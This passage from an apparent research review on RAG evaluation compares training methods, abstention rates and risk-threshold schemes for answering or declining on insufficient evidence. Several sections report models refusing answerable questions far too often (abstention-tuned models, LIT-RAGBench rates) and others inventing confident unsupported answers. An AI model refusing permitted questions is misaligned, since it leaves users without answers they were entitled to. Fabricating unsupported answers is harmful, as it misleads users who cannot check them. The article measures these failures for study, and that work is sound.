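| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

RARE raised the scores of the two Qwen models by about 2 points but lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 3.4 points, with declines on all three datasets. With Qwen3-30B, the simple prompting method scored 52.8, nearly as high as RARE, and required no training. The evidence that RARE helps with RAG is therefore weak, although either kind of reinforcement learning nearly doubled the DeepSeek model's score.

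Fine-tuning made all three models worse, which seems to contradict the results of Jin and colleagues and of Amiraz and colleagues. The paper attributes this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The three models were reasoning models, and their training data covered many kinds of task, whereas the other two studies trained models to give short answers and tested them on similar questions. Fine-tuning can evidently help with a narrow task and still damage a model's reasoning.

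### How often models answer without enough evidence

All of these methods are meant to produce more correct answers. A system can also avoid errors by declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient, but models often answer anyway. The table shows what five models did in the 52 cases from Joren and colleagues' test set that human annotators had labelled insufficient.

| Model | Wrong answers | Refusals | Correct answers |
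|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 29 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 26 | 5 |

With so few cases, small differences between models mean little, but Gemini 1.5 Pro gave more than twice as many wrong answers as GPT-4o. Gemini was wrong almost three times as often without sufficient context (about 40% of cases) as with it (14.3%).

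Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval makes models less likely to decline to answer. On FreshQA, a dataset about changing facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without retrieval and 18.6% with it. The researchers suggest that any context may make a model more confident. However, 77.4% of the contexts were sufficient, and a model that declined only when the context was insufficient would have declined 22.6% of the time, so most of the drop is desirable.

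Thakur and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring abstention only on questions that the model shouldn't be able to answer. They built 300 such questions from pages added to a wiki about the video game *Minecraft* after March 2025, and let 27 models search only the older pages. Another 700 questions had answers in the older pages. Models could also answer from memory, so they were supposed to decline only when neither their memory nor the older pages had the answer.

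Retrieval made models decline the unanswerable questions more often. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average rate rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with five passages. The passages apparently helped models detect what was missing. For example, one question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B pointed this out and declined, but Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor wasn't a recognised item and would provide 0 points, then offered the figure for gold.

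Letting models request up to two more rounds of search undid part of the gain. The rate of correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). When asked about an unfamiliar creature called a Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B declined after one search, but after further searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Adding query rewriting and reranking also lowered abstention in all 12 models tested. This agrees with Amiraz and colleagues' finding that reranking leaves more distracting passages at the top, although Thakur and colleagues didn't score the passages for distraction.

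Larger models were more accurate on the answerable questions, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. A developer therefore can't assume that a newer or larger generator will be better at declining to answer.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A separate model can check whether the context is sufficient and make the system decline to answer if it isn't, but this would also lose some correct answers. On the larger datasets tested by Joren and colleagues, leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was labelled insufficient. Some of these correct answers came from knowledge the model gained in training, some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others combined such knowledge with part of the context.

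Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the generator's confidence. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers per question and had the model judge each answer five times. A logistic regression then estimated the risk of a wrong answer:

P(wrong) = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · sufficiency)

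Here sufficiency is 1 or 0, σ is the same squeezing function as in UDCG, and the β values are weights learned from examples. The system declines to answer when the risk is above a threshold.

The threshold trades coverage, the share of questions the system answers, for accuracy on those questions. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it instead declines the 30 riskiest, of which it had answered 24 wrong and 6 right, its coverage falls to 70% and its accuracy on the rest rises to 77% (54 out of 70).

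At about 70% coverage on HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label to confidence improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5% over confidence alone. At equal coverage, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B at its most accurate settings. On MuSiQue, the label made no difference for Gemma because the regression gave it no weight. The method is easy to adjust because it doesn't change the generator, but it requires labelled examples and extra model calls.

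### Training a model to decline

Joren and colleagues also tried to train the generator to abstain. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions with their contexts, and in two of three versions they replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know".

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Correct answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
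| "I don't know" for a random fifth | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" for a fifth, all with insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

The trained models declined less often than the untrained one, even after training on 400 examples of "I don't know". The training data may have taught them to answer even when the context was insufficient. If insufficient contexts were as common in training as in the test questions (55.4%), about 700 of them kept the correct answer as the target, while 400 had the target changed to "I don't know". The researchers also picked the version of each model with the most correct answers, which favours versions that rarely decline.

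Other training has made models decline much more often, but also attempt fewer answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues found this in all three abstention-tuned models they tested. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. None of the three offered a clearly better combination of abstention and answering than the ordinary models did.

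One of the three was *Abstain-R1* (2026), whose training rewards a model for declining to answer and for correctly explaining what is missing. In that paper's tests, the model still performed well on answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* may have found a different result partly because it used different questions or because the model required a change of prompt template.

Won and colleagues found that a single Llama model trained to refuse noisy document sets was similarly over-cautious. On RealtimeQA, it attempted only two of the 34 answerable questions. The two-stage Sieve and Sage, in which a small classifier handles the contradictory sets, attempted 23 and got them all right. But on NQ-wiki, the two-stage system attempted fewer answerable questions than the single model and answered fewer correctly (592 against 644 out of 889).

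On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Sieve and Sage gave 140 "incorrect" answers, compared with 323 for an untrained Llama, and abstained "correctly" 289 times, compared with 113. However, only 159 of the document sets lacked the answer, so at least 130 of the "correct" abstentions were on sets that included both a document with the answer and a misleading one. Under this scoring, only a refusal counts as correct for those sets.

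System accuracy can be misleading. On the biology dataset BioASQ, Sieve and Sage attempted 64 of the 75 answerable questions and got none right, so its 42.8% system accuracy came entirely from refusals.

Models without special training can also decline to answer too often. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined when the evidence was sufficient. The rate was 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.0% for Qwen3-235B. A model may therefore have a low rate of wrong answers only because it declines often.

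### Answering from memory or declining

The Hard training of Amiraz and colleagues would be harmful in a system meant to answer only from its documents, because it rewards the model for giving Lincoln's birthday from memory when all five passages are about his relatives. Answering from memory is useful in a general assistant, but in a system for a law firm's files it could produce an answer that no document supports and that the user can't check.

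Accuracy doesn't show this drawback because wrong answers and refusals score the same. After Hard training, Llama still failed on 68% of the Natural Questions prompts that lacked the answer. Amiraz and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were refusals, but the Mistral model that Joren and colleagues trained only on correct answers stopped declining to answer altogether. Its correct answers rose by 2.6 points and its wrong answers by 9.2.

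The right measure depends on what the system should do when the search fails.

| Use | If no passage has the answer | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant whose users want its best guess | Answer from memory | Accuracy on all questions, reported separately for prompts with and without the answer |
| Legal, medical or company system restricted to its documents | Decline | How often it answers with insufficient context, and how often it declines with sufficient context |
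| System that may use both documents and memory | Answer if either source is good enough, otherwise decline | Coverage and accuracy on the questions it answers, plus correct abstention on questions that neither source can answer |

In the document-only system, a correct answer from memory should count as a failure if the passages don't support it. The system needs both measures, because a model that always declined to answer would get a perfect score on the first.

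For the other two uses, a developer can decide when to answer by putting a cost on errors. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*c*. If the model is right with probability *a*, answering is better than declining when

*a* − *c*(1 − *a*) > 0, or *c* < *a* / (1 − *a*)

The Hard-trained Llama's accuracy was 32.0% on Natural Questions prompts without an answer, so always answering them is worthwhile only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one. On TriviaQA, where its accuracy was 68.9%, the harm could be up to 2.2 times the benefit. It might therefore be better for the same model to guess on trivia questions and decline to answer another set. This is hard to achieve with a single instruction or a single round of training. An adjustable threshold like that of Joren and colleagues can do it, as long as its risk estimates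 remain accurate on the new questions.
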